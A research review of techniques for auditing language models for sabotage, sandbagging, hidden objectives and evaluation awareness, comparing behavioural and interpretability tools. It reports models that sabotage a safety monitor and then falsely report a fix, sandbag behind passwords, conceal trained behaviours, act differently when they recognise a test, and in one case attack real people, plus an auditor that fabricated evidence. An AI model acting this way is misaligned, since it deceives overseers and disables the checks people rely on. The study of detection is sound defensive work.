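Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The evidence was often blatant. For example, when a user asked one saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns return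 empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

The auditing agent did much worse without Bowman. Its summary report and average scores revealed only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage, although the agent had usually scored the incriminating transcripts from the other two saboteurs correctly. Combining thousands of results hid the evidence. For example, if 2,090 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for sabotage and ten score 10, the average is 2.04, almost the same as if every transcript had scored 2. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those that scored high for bizarre behaviour.

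All five models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the averages harder to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. Other features of the experiment made the saboteurs easier to catch. They were supposed to sabotage only Anthropic, but they also sabotaged some unrelated coding work. The agent also obtained confessions by writing the start of a model's reply or by reading its scratchpad, which may work only on models trained in these ways. But Bowman also found sabotage itself in all three saboteurs, so the result probably didn't depend on the confessions.

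The more serious limitation is that the team had not trained any of the models to hide. A saboteur could do slightly worse work than it was capable of, so that each flaw looked like an honest mistake. No single transcript would then be proof of sabotage, so the auditor would have to compare average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

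### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Developers might release a model with too few safeguards if it hid a dangerous ability this way. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging. A red team made two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and a blue team had to tell them apart.

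The sandbaggers, both versions of Llama 3.3 70B, performed badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Their scores had to rise by at least 10 percentage points with the password, to show that they had the ability. The red team could also give models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 example answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly.

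| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts and varying prompts | Missed a model that imitated a weaker one, and raised false alarms over harmless habits |
| Deception probes | Indicated deception by one sandbagger on many tests, but harmless habits also set them off |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored every sandbagger to full performance, but sometimes improved benign models too |
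| Training on other tests, or training against refusals | Neither removed nor reliably detected sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders, used only after the game | Showed promise, but without strong evidence that they would have changed the result |

The black-box methods failed largely because the red team trained the sandbaggers to copy a weaker model's outputs, including the probability it gave to each possible next token. A model that has simply learned to give wrong answers may make mistakes that no weak model would make. These sandbaggers' mistakes looked like those of a model that didn't know the answers, so reading more transcripts wouldn't have helped much.

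Internal methods did not clearly solve the problem. Taylor and colleagues considered the probes much more effective than black-box methods, but the blue team struggled to calibrate them and couldn't tell which warnings were correct. The team examined SAE features only after learning which models were sandbagging, which makes suspicious features much easier to find.

The most successful method still judged the model by its outputs, but the tester had to train the model first. Someone with only a chat window couldn't do that, so this result weakens the argument that behavioural testers need no special access. Developers can use the method, though, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for now. Before measuring a dangerous ability, a developer can train the model on a few correct answers from the same test. The score should then be closer to the model's real ability, even if nobody knows whether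 it had been sandbagging.

The contest may have been harder than real audits, because the red team trained the models directly to fool the testers. In an earlier trial with simpler models, black-box methods mostly worked but missed one sandbagger. But a model locked by a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals. The two games included only ten models in total and one blue team, which is too little data for a reliable detection rate.

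### When a model recognises a test

The main objection to behavioural testing is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

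A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without acting any differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance and argues that it matters more than awareness. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, Anthropic's readings of the model's internals connected awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. But cheema found little in the company's report about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

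A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used only one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. If other tasks gave similar results, a tester whose scenarios were obviously artificial could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

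Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought nobody would be hurt. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

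Evaluation awareness mainly undermines test results that show no problems, and the NLA readings suggest that a model often doesn't mention this awareness. Defenders of behavioural testing therefore try to make tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

### Realistic scenarios and replayed conversations

One approach is to make the simulated scenarios more realistic. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added measures to do this, as well as 70 new scenarios. In March, Anthropic described a way to measure how easily Petri's coding audits can be told apart from real use, which at least lets testers find out which scenarios look fake. Anthropic also tested whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments made the audits more convincing.

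OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and deleting the old model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, which automated graders check for misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given fault is a forecast of how often that fault will occur after release, and OpenAI can check the forecast once the model is in use.

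The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from several releases of GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about using tools. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance, while the others were retrospective. Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger.

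Forecasting the direction of a change is easier than forecasting its size, and it may be enough to show a developer where a new model is getting worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for faults whose rate changed by at least half in GPT-5.4, replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts can show what a model does under pressure, but they poorly predict how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

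The replays also revealed a fault that OpenAI had not listed beforehand. GPT-5.1 would use a browser tool as a calculator and present this to the user as a search. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the traffic it studied, and the company's automated audit would have caught it before release.

Replays seem to avoid most of the problem of evaluation awareness. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional evaluations such as SWE-bench. A model may still behave better when it classifies a conversation as a test. But if it classifies replays and real conversations as tests equally often, its good behaviour should be about equally common in both, and the forecast will still be roughly right. A model could detect differences that it doesn't report,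 but OpenAI found a similar match when it searched the models' written reasoning for mentions of being evaluated.

Agents are harder to replay, because they read and change files, and repeating their actions on a live system could be dangerous. OpenAI used another language model to imitate the tools, and tested whether a classifier could tell simulated runs from real ones. A perfect imitation would fool the classifier 50% of the time. A basic simulator fooled it 11.6% of the time, but one with access to the original files and past tool results fooled it 49.5% of the time. OpenAI then used 120,000 of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 to simulate the internal use of GPT-5.5.

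Most outside testers don't have private traffic, so OpenAI also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The estimated rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is a useful approximation for an outside auditor, but less useful for choosing between two models with similar rates.

Rare failures remain a problem for any test of this kind. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million messages, a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations may also contain few of the opportunities that a more capable model will get, so a model waiting for an unusual chance to sabotage might never encounter one in the sample. OpenAI replays only one reply at a time,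 which leaves out plans that unfold over several turns.

Replaying more conversations helps only if the graders can detect misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* treats this as a separate requirement from the number of samples. For some faults, OpenAI's graders depend on the model's written reasoning, so they could miss misbehaviour in a replay if the model left out the important steps.

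## Whether searching inside the model finds weaknesses sooner or more cheaply

Behavioural testers pay for every test they run, whereas most of the cost of an internal tool comes before its first result. The cost per confirmed weakness allows for this difference. It is the total cost of an audit, including building its tools, divided by the number of weaknesses that someone has reproduced. False leads therefore add to the cost but not to the count. If F is the fixed cost of a tool, c the cost of one test, p the share of tests that reveal a weakness and W the number of weaknesses confirmed, then

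cost per confirmed weakness = F/W + c/p

Suppose each test costs $10 and the model fails 10% of randomly chosen tests. Random testing has no setup cost, so it costs $10/0.1 = $100 per failure found. An internal score costs $2,000 to build, and the model fails 30% of the cases the score ranks highest. Testing those cases costs $10/0.3 = $33.33 per failure, or $66.67 less, so the score recovers its cost after $2,000/$66.67 = 30 failures. Finding 30 failures costs $3,000 with either method, which covers 300 random tests or the score and 100 ranked tests.

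The fixed cost varies a lot between tools. At an assumed $3.50 per GPU-hour, and excluding researchers' salaries, the reinforcement learning stage of the NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model would cost about $2,000, while an activation oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $35.

Ranking tests saves the most money when failures are rare. If the rates were 1% and 3% instead of 10% and 30%, an auditor would recover the cost of the same score after finding three failures. Ranking saves little when most tests fail. On one model's two-hop questions, ranking by compositional interference raised average precision from 0.78 to 0.87. At $10 a test, an auditor would have to find about 1,500 failures to recover $2,000.

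Thirty failures may also share one cause. An auditor looking for a concealed objective may have only one thing to find, in which case it makes more sense to divide the cost of an audit by its chance of success.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and behavioural tools on far more models than the four-team auditing game did. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to play an invented assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the rest from 40,000 documents about invented evaluations in which the assistant had behaved that way.

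The team then trained every model not to confess. The milder method gave the model examples of replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Each of the 14 behaviours was taught in two ways and concealed in two ways, which produced 56 models. After the stronger training, the models confessed in about 1 to 2% of attempts.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

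| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts written by a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, prompts written by a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (fixing the start of a reply), prompts written by a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
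| Transcripts from Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

With the best tool, an auditor would need about 1.7 runs per success instead of 2.8. The tool is therefore worth using if it adds less than about 63% to the cost of a run.

The case for the five internal tools (two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and an activation oracle) is weaker. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, which would justify adding about 17% to the cost of a run. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without them. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on average.

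These are only rough estimates of value because the team limited how much the agent wrote, not the total cost of each audit. The limit didn't count the text that tools returned or the work of building the tools. If an audit produces ten guesses and one is correct, someone also has to check all ten.

None of the twelve tools helped much with the hardest targets, the conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. Nine did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

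### Why generated prompts did best

With the three best tools, the agent does not have to think up prompts. It can give a hint, such as "political topics", and a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts. The tool runs them all and returns the replies.

Text completion removes the chat format, so the target continues raw text instead of replying as an assistant. This suits document-trained models, which learned from similar text. On these models, the tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Some of its success may therefore come from how the researchers trained the models.

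Having the target write the user's messages revealed a behaviour that no internal tool helped to find. One pair of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When these models wrote the user's messages, they often made the user an Anthropic employee. The agent then tested how they treated such users and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

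Without the helper, the same sampling tools were no better than chat, partly because the agent hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Much of the advantage therefore came from persistence, which could also help an internal tool.

The internal tools had no comparable help. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned readings from 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others or ask the oracle its own questions. If it suspected a bias towards Russia, it couldn't read the activations while the model discussed Russia. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against these internal tools in the form the agent received them, but weaker evidence that activations contain less useful information than outputs. It also didn't include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to raise an agent's win rate in another auditing game from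 under 3% to at least 12%.

Even so, some internal readings gave the agent a useful lead. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With an SAE it found the behaviour in 8, because the SAE showed features for AI governance that the agent then asked about. With the oracle it succeeded in 14. But text completion and prefilling, with a helper, each reached 15 without access to the model's internals.

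### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that agents stop using a tool too soon, and another is that a noisy tool takes time away from better methods. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults. Petri's transcripts had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many tested ideas taken from Petri. Access to Petri made some behaviours easier to identify and others harder. The agent identified deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17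 without it, but identified excessive concern for animals in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without.

A third cause is that a clue is easier to recognise when one already knows the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is clearly relevant in hindsight, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The language model that judged whether the tools had produced evidence already knew the hidden behaviour, so its judgements probably overstated how useful the tools would be to an auditor.

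A more skilled auditor might narrow the gap. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit models whose hidden behaviour was written in their system prompt. Its audit quality score rose to 72.7, above the 68.0 of the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its skill transferred to AuditBench models. It learned to vary one condition at a time and compare the replies. In earlier attempts, rewarding alarming findings or correct guesses had led it to fabricate evidence or assert unsupported conclusions. A full cost comparison should include such training as a fixed cost of behavioural testing, just as it includes the cost of an NLA.

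### What the auditor knows beforehand

A small change to the auditor's instructions can also change the measured results a great deal. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (*Audit tools of the trade*) ran Petri with two auditor models and two target models, mostly 20 times per condition. They looked for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. A panel of judge models scored each transcript from 1 to 10.

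Some auditors received a real open-source codebase. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, the codebase cut the average reward hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 for the other. GPT-5.6 Sol had found almost no reward hacking without the codebase, so its scores had little room to fall. Other auditors received transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark, and the scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

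Slater and colleagues got most of the same increase when they supplied only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, which suggests that most of the increase did not come from the auditor learning the target's habits from the transcripts. The increase also disappeared when they described reward hacking to the auditor differently. Neither the codebase nor the transcripts had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

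The study didn't test internal tools or AuditBench's agent, but it raises a problem for any comparison between them. An internal reading gives an auditor both a measurement of the model and a suggestion about where to look. If the words "AI regulation" in the prompt would have helped as much as an SAE feature with that label, little of the auditor's success is due to the SAE. For a good comparison, researchers would give some auditors plausible hints that did not come from the target's activations. They would also have to put as much effort into the behavioural auditor's prompt as into the internal tool.

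### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Developers usually have an earlier version of the model they are auditing, so they can look for what changed. This method, called model diffing, can compare the two versions' weights, activations or outputs.

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a cheap method that uses weights. The auditor subtracts each of the original model's weight matrices from the fine-tuned version, which gives a matrix of changes ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits the changes into simple parts:

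ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in a layer's input and adds to one direction u in its output. Each part has a strength σ, and the strongest comes first. The method adds only the strongest part back to the original model, then tests the resulting model with 15 questions about its quirks.

The stable rank indicates how much this discards. It is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest square. For example, strengths of 10, 3 and 1 give 110/100 = 1.1, so the first part dominates. Most matrices in the AuditBench models examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers guessed that the strongest part would contain the hidden behaviour and that the weaker parts would contain the effects of training the model not to confess, but they haven't verified this.

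The method found the behaviour in 85 to 98% of attempts on document-trained models and 18 to 38% on conversation-trained ones. The higher figures are impressive for so few questions, but they aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's because GPT-5 made the guesses instead of Haiku 4.5, and the auditor needed the original model. The lower figures may reflect the models' limited ability to report their own behaviour. Before any concealment training, conversation-trained models confessed 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for document-trained models, so undoing that training would often not produce a confession from conversation-trained models. In a test on the model with 52 planted biases, the strongest part alone revealed none, and the strongest three together revealed three.

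A later paper presented at the ICML conference in 2026, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, compared this method with adversarial decoding, which needs only the models' output probabilities. Adversarial decoding favours tokens that are more likely under the fine-tuned model than under the original. In a simple version, the auditor multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability for each token by the ratio of that probability to the original's. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "Anthropic" from 0.1% to 2% and leaves "the" at 30%. "Anthropic" then scores 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and "the" scores 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the auditor sees a word that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

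Adversarial decoding matched the SVD method. It also worked without the original model by using a reference model with a prompt about safety. This suggests that the comparison between two models matters more than access to the weights. The paper calls the method black-box, but it requires token probabilities, which many chat services don't provide.

Other studies support the same conclusion. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) used output probabilities to recover planted facts word for word, including names and numbers. A method that compared activations, with full access to the weights, gave only vague descriptions, such as that a model seemed to know something about baking. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' scores for each token on a fixed set of texts, without steering either model. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that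 compared outputs did about as well as an SAE-based method and usually described the differences more abstractly.

Comparing two models does not always reveal the behaviour an auditor is looking for. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that agents with access to two models beat agents with access to one when the change was subtle. But on a model organism trained to have a secret behaviour, the diffing agents found differences without finding the secret. The researchers attributed this failure to the model organism. That may be right, but an auditor of a real model would also have to separate the important differences from the rest.

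An auditor could avoid even the cost of prompting the model by reading its weight changes directly. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model that read a one-page summary of the changes found some backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger) but missed most other kinds of hidden rule. This could be a useful and very cheap first check, though a negative result would be weak evidence that the model has no hidden rules.

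*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by fine-tuning between 3 and 25% of a model's parameters on it. The behaviour then becomes more noticeable in models that already had it than in models that didn't. This separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, Qwen3-14B, but the difference disappeared when the auditor trained too many parameters. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour first, and do a training run to check it.

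Most of these experiments used models with one narrow change. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such changes may be easier to find than problems that develop gradually during ordinary training. A new commercial model differs from its predecessor in many ways, so sorting through the differences could take much more work.

### Tools that need no training

One way to reduce the setup work is to use the model's existing neurons. Each neuron in an MLP layer multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. An auditor can therefore use the activation to detect a concept and the vector to steer the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested both uses without training anything or collecting labelled examples.

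A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words that the Jacobian lens associated with their output. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

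Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. They also examined models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the removal methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead, a fragile safeguard that a developer would want to know about before release. Examining the neurons helped show how the methods hid it.

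Using neurons still takes work, since somebody has to produce their descriptions and check them. This work may also grow with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active for each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. An auditor tracing a whole computation would therefore have more neurons to examine in a larger model, though one who needed only a few neurons for a particular concept might have little extra work.

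### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs take more compute to build than some other methods, and in 2025 several teams found that they also performed worse. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes based on SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 classification tasks. They included difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels, where a dictionary of meaningful features might help. SAEs did better on some tasks but gave no consistent advantage.

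*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting steered models better than any of the internal methods it tested. For detecting concepts, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than taking the difference between average activations on text with and without the concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

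These tests gave every method a named concept, and usually labelled examples of it. An SAE is supposed to be most useful when the auditor has neither, so doing worse than a probe here doesn't show that it is useless for discovery. AuditBench did test discovery, and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. However, the team used an SAE made for the original Llama, so it might have had no features for what fine-tuning added.

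Since then, researchers have become more willing to choose tools by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team advises starting with prompting, probing, steering or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when those fail. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team describes a similar change, from a long-term effort to explain whole networks to work that should help with safety within about 18 months. Its new priorities include tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't mention.

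The cheapest behavioural method may also become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model writes down less of its important reasoning, an auditor will have to run more tests to learn the same amount, and an internal tool that was once too expensive could become worthwhile. The 2025 results therefore support trying simple methods first, but they don't show that those methods will always be cheaper.

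### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the speed of an internal search with that of skilled human red-teamers working on the same model. The original auditing game comes closest. One researcher with an SAE succeeded in 90 minutes, while the one team with only black-box access failed. The other three teams succeeded, but they had the training data as well as the model's internals, so it is unclear how much the internals helped.

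A suitable trial would use models with several planted weaknesses: tasks they fail, safeguards that break under pressure and objectives they conceal. It would also include models with no planted weaknesses, to measure false alarms, and some ordinary commercial models. Experienced red-teamers would audit some models with prompts alone and others with internal tools as well, in random order, so that one very good team wouldn't decide the result. A third condition would provide hints that didn't come from the target's activations, to test for the problem raised by Slater and colleagues.

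Every audit would have the same budget for salaries, computing and tool-building. The organisers would report the cost of each tool separately, because a developer who reuses a tool on ten models pays only a tenth of its cost per model. Judges who didn't know which tools a team had used would reproduce each finding and count failures with the same cause once. They would separately count failures that appear only when activations are altered. The main results would be the time to the first confirmed weakness and the total cost per confirmed weakness, including the cost of audits that found nothing.

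Such a trial would be expensive. If internal tools raised the chance of a successful audit from 35% to 50%, a simple comparison would need about 170 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At eight hours per audit, that is about 2,700 hours of skilled work. Having the same people work under each condition or using agents for a first round would reduce that number. But the agents would have to be able to choose what to examine inside the model, and AuditBench's agent mostly could not.

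## How many of a model's weaknesses such audits can cover

The cost per confirmed weakness doesn't measure how many weaknesses an audit has missed. An audit that finds 38 weaknesses has covered 95% if the model has 40, and 19% if it has 200. Nobody knows the total for any model in real use, and it depends on what counts as one weakness. A model that helps plan burglaries when asked in Hindi, Urdu or Bengali could be counted as having three weaknesses or one.

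Auditors can more easily describe where they have looked. They need to do this separately for concepts, combinations of concepts, layers and tokens, and real situations, because an audit can cover one of these thoroughly and another hardly at all.

### Where an audit has looked

As a list of concepts grows, it soon has more combinations than anyone can test. A list of 500 concepts has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs and 500 × 499 × 498 / 6 = 20,708,500 triples. At $10 a test, testing all the pairs would cost about $1.2 million, and testing all the triples about $207 million.

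The compositional interference score from Lu and colleagues can rank triples of concepts with little computation. If each concept has one vector, a triple's score depends only on the three angles between its members, so the 124,750 cosines between pairs of 500 concepts are enough to rank all 20.7 million triples. But testing just the top 1% would still take about 207,000 prompts. Because the score uses only angles between pairs, it would also miss a failure that occurs when three well-separated concepts are combined.

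The work also multiplies with the number of layers and tokens. A model with 80 layers computes 800,000 activations for a 10,000-token transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a sample of 50 tokens. If a revealing passage takes up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, a random sample of that size has only about a 22% chance of including any of it. Reading nearby tokens may not help either. In the blackmail test, the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's stated suspicion did not mention it.

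Activations exist only for inputs the model has been run on, so an audit that reads them covers only the situations its prompts cover. An agent that spends hours changing a company's files may reach states that no short question would produce. Transcripts of such work are often too long to read in full with an NLA, so the auditor has to choose excerpts. Methods that compare weights can detect a change without prompts, but somebody still has to work out which situations would make it affect the model's behavior.

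### Concepts missing from the list

A concept missing from the auditor's list sometimes causes a contradiction among the concepts on it. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. In the paper's example, a traveller who believes the Earth is flat tracks the distances to the North and South Poles, expecting one to grow as the other shrinks. Diving into the ocean shortens both, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

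The method needs a prediction task, such as detecting sarcasm, and a direction for each listed concept. An SAE trained on the same activations supplies candidates for the missing concept. Two listed concepts r and l and a candidate j are "frustrated" if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(Sᵣ × Sₗ)

where Z is the similarity between the listed concepts, and Sᵣ and Sₗ are their similarities to the candidate. In news headlines, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, so Z is negative, but strong feeling goes with both. If its similarities to them are 0.6 and 0.5, the product is +0.3 and the signs disagree. The pair's frustration score is then 0.3, unless another candidate contradicts the pair more strongly.

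Ordinary cosines did not detect the problem, so the researchers gave more weight to directions that affect the prediction. They trained a classifier on the task and replaced u · w in the cosine formula with uᵀFw. F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ over cases where the classifier was uncertain, p is the classifier's probability, and g is the gradient of its score.

Parisini and colleagues tested the method on sarcastic headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. In each task they trained one model with two listed concepts and another with those two and a third. The frustration between the original two was lower in the second model, though the difference only just reached statistical significance in both tasks.

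An auditor would face a harder problem than the researchers, who already knew the missing concept and had chosen one that conflicted with the other two. They also used small models that encode text or images, not chat assistants. In their simulations, the score was lower when the missing concept was independent of the listed ones, because there was then no contradiction to find. An auditor could look for such concepts by comparing a predictor that uses only the listed concepts with one that uses the whole activation. If the second did much better, something relevant would be missing from the list, but the auditor couldn't tell from the comparison what it was.

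### Features missing from a dictionary

A concept may also be missing from the SAE. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features each. Two SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions closely matched a learned feature (a cosine above 0.8). Another design recovered 99.9% of the directions. When the researchers made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text, no design recovered more than 43%. The first two designs recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

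This pattern is a problem for audits because the concepts an auditor worries about may be rare in the SAE's training text. Such rarity is probably why the SAE in the auditing game with 52 planted biases missed the concept of reward-model bias.

Chess allows a test on a trained network because the state of the board is known. The best SAEs scored 0.48 on how well single features identified properties of the board, while linear probes scored 0.98. The model's activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not isolate. The probes had an advantage, however, because they were trained to detect these specific properties.

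### Unexplained variance

NLAs leave 20 to 40% of the variance in activations unexplained, and making a tool larger may not remove the gap. For SAEs on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report a fitted formula for the unexplained share:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × w^(−0.317)

where w is the number of features in the dictionary. With 16,384 features the formula gives 31%, and with 64 times as many it gives 22%. If the trend continues beyond the sizes tested, no SAE of this kind would get below 18.6%.

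An auditor can't use these percentages to estimate what share of weaknesses a tool will miss, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour. In one experiment, the part of a concept vector that the Jacobian lens could describe with 16 words held only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest of the vector instead, it appeared in only 5%. A direction with high variance can also have almost no effect on behaviour. One SAE used 593 features for such a direction, which had no function after the first token.

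Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't state, although other internal methods can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would find such information. They have not seen this limit cause problems in their audits so far, but an audit that used only NLAs might not reveal such problems.

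### The choice of layer

In the same auditing game, explanations from an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models and sometimes named the invented study that described their biases. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with only the later layer would have seen several biases but not their connection to reward models.

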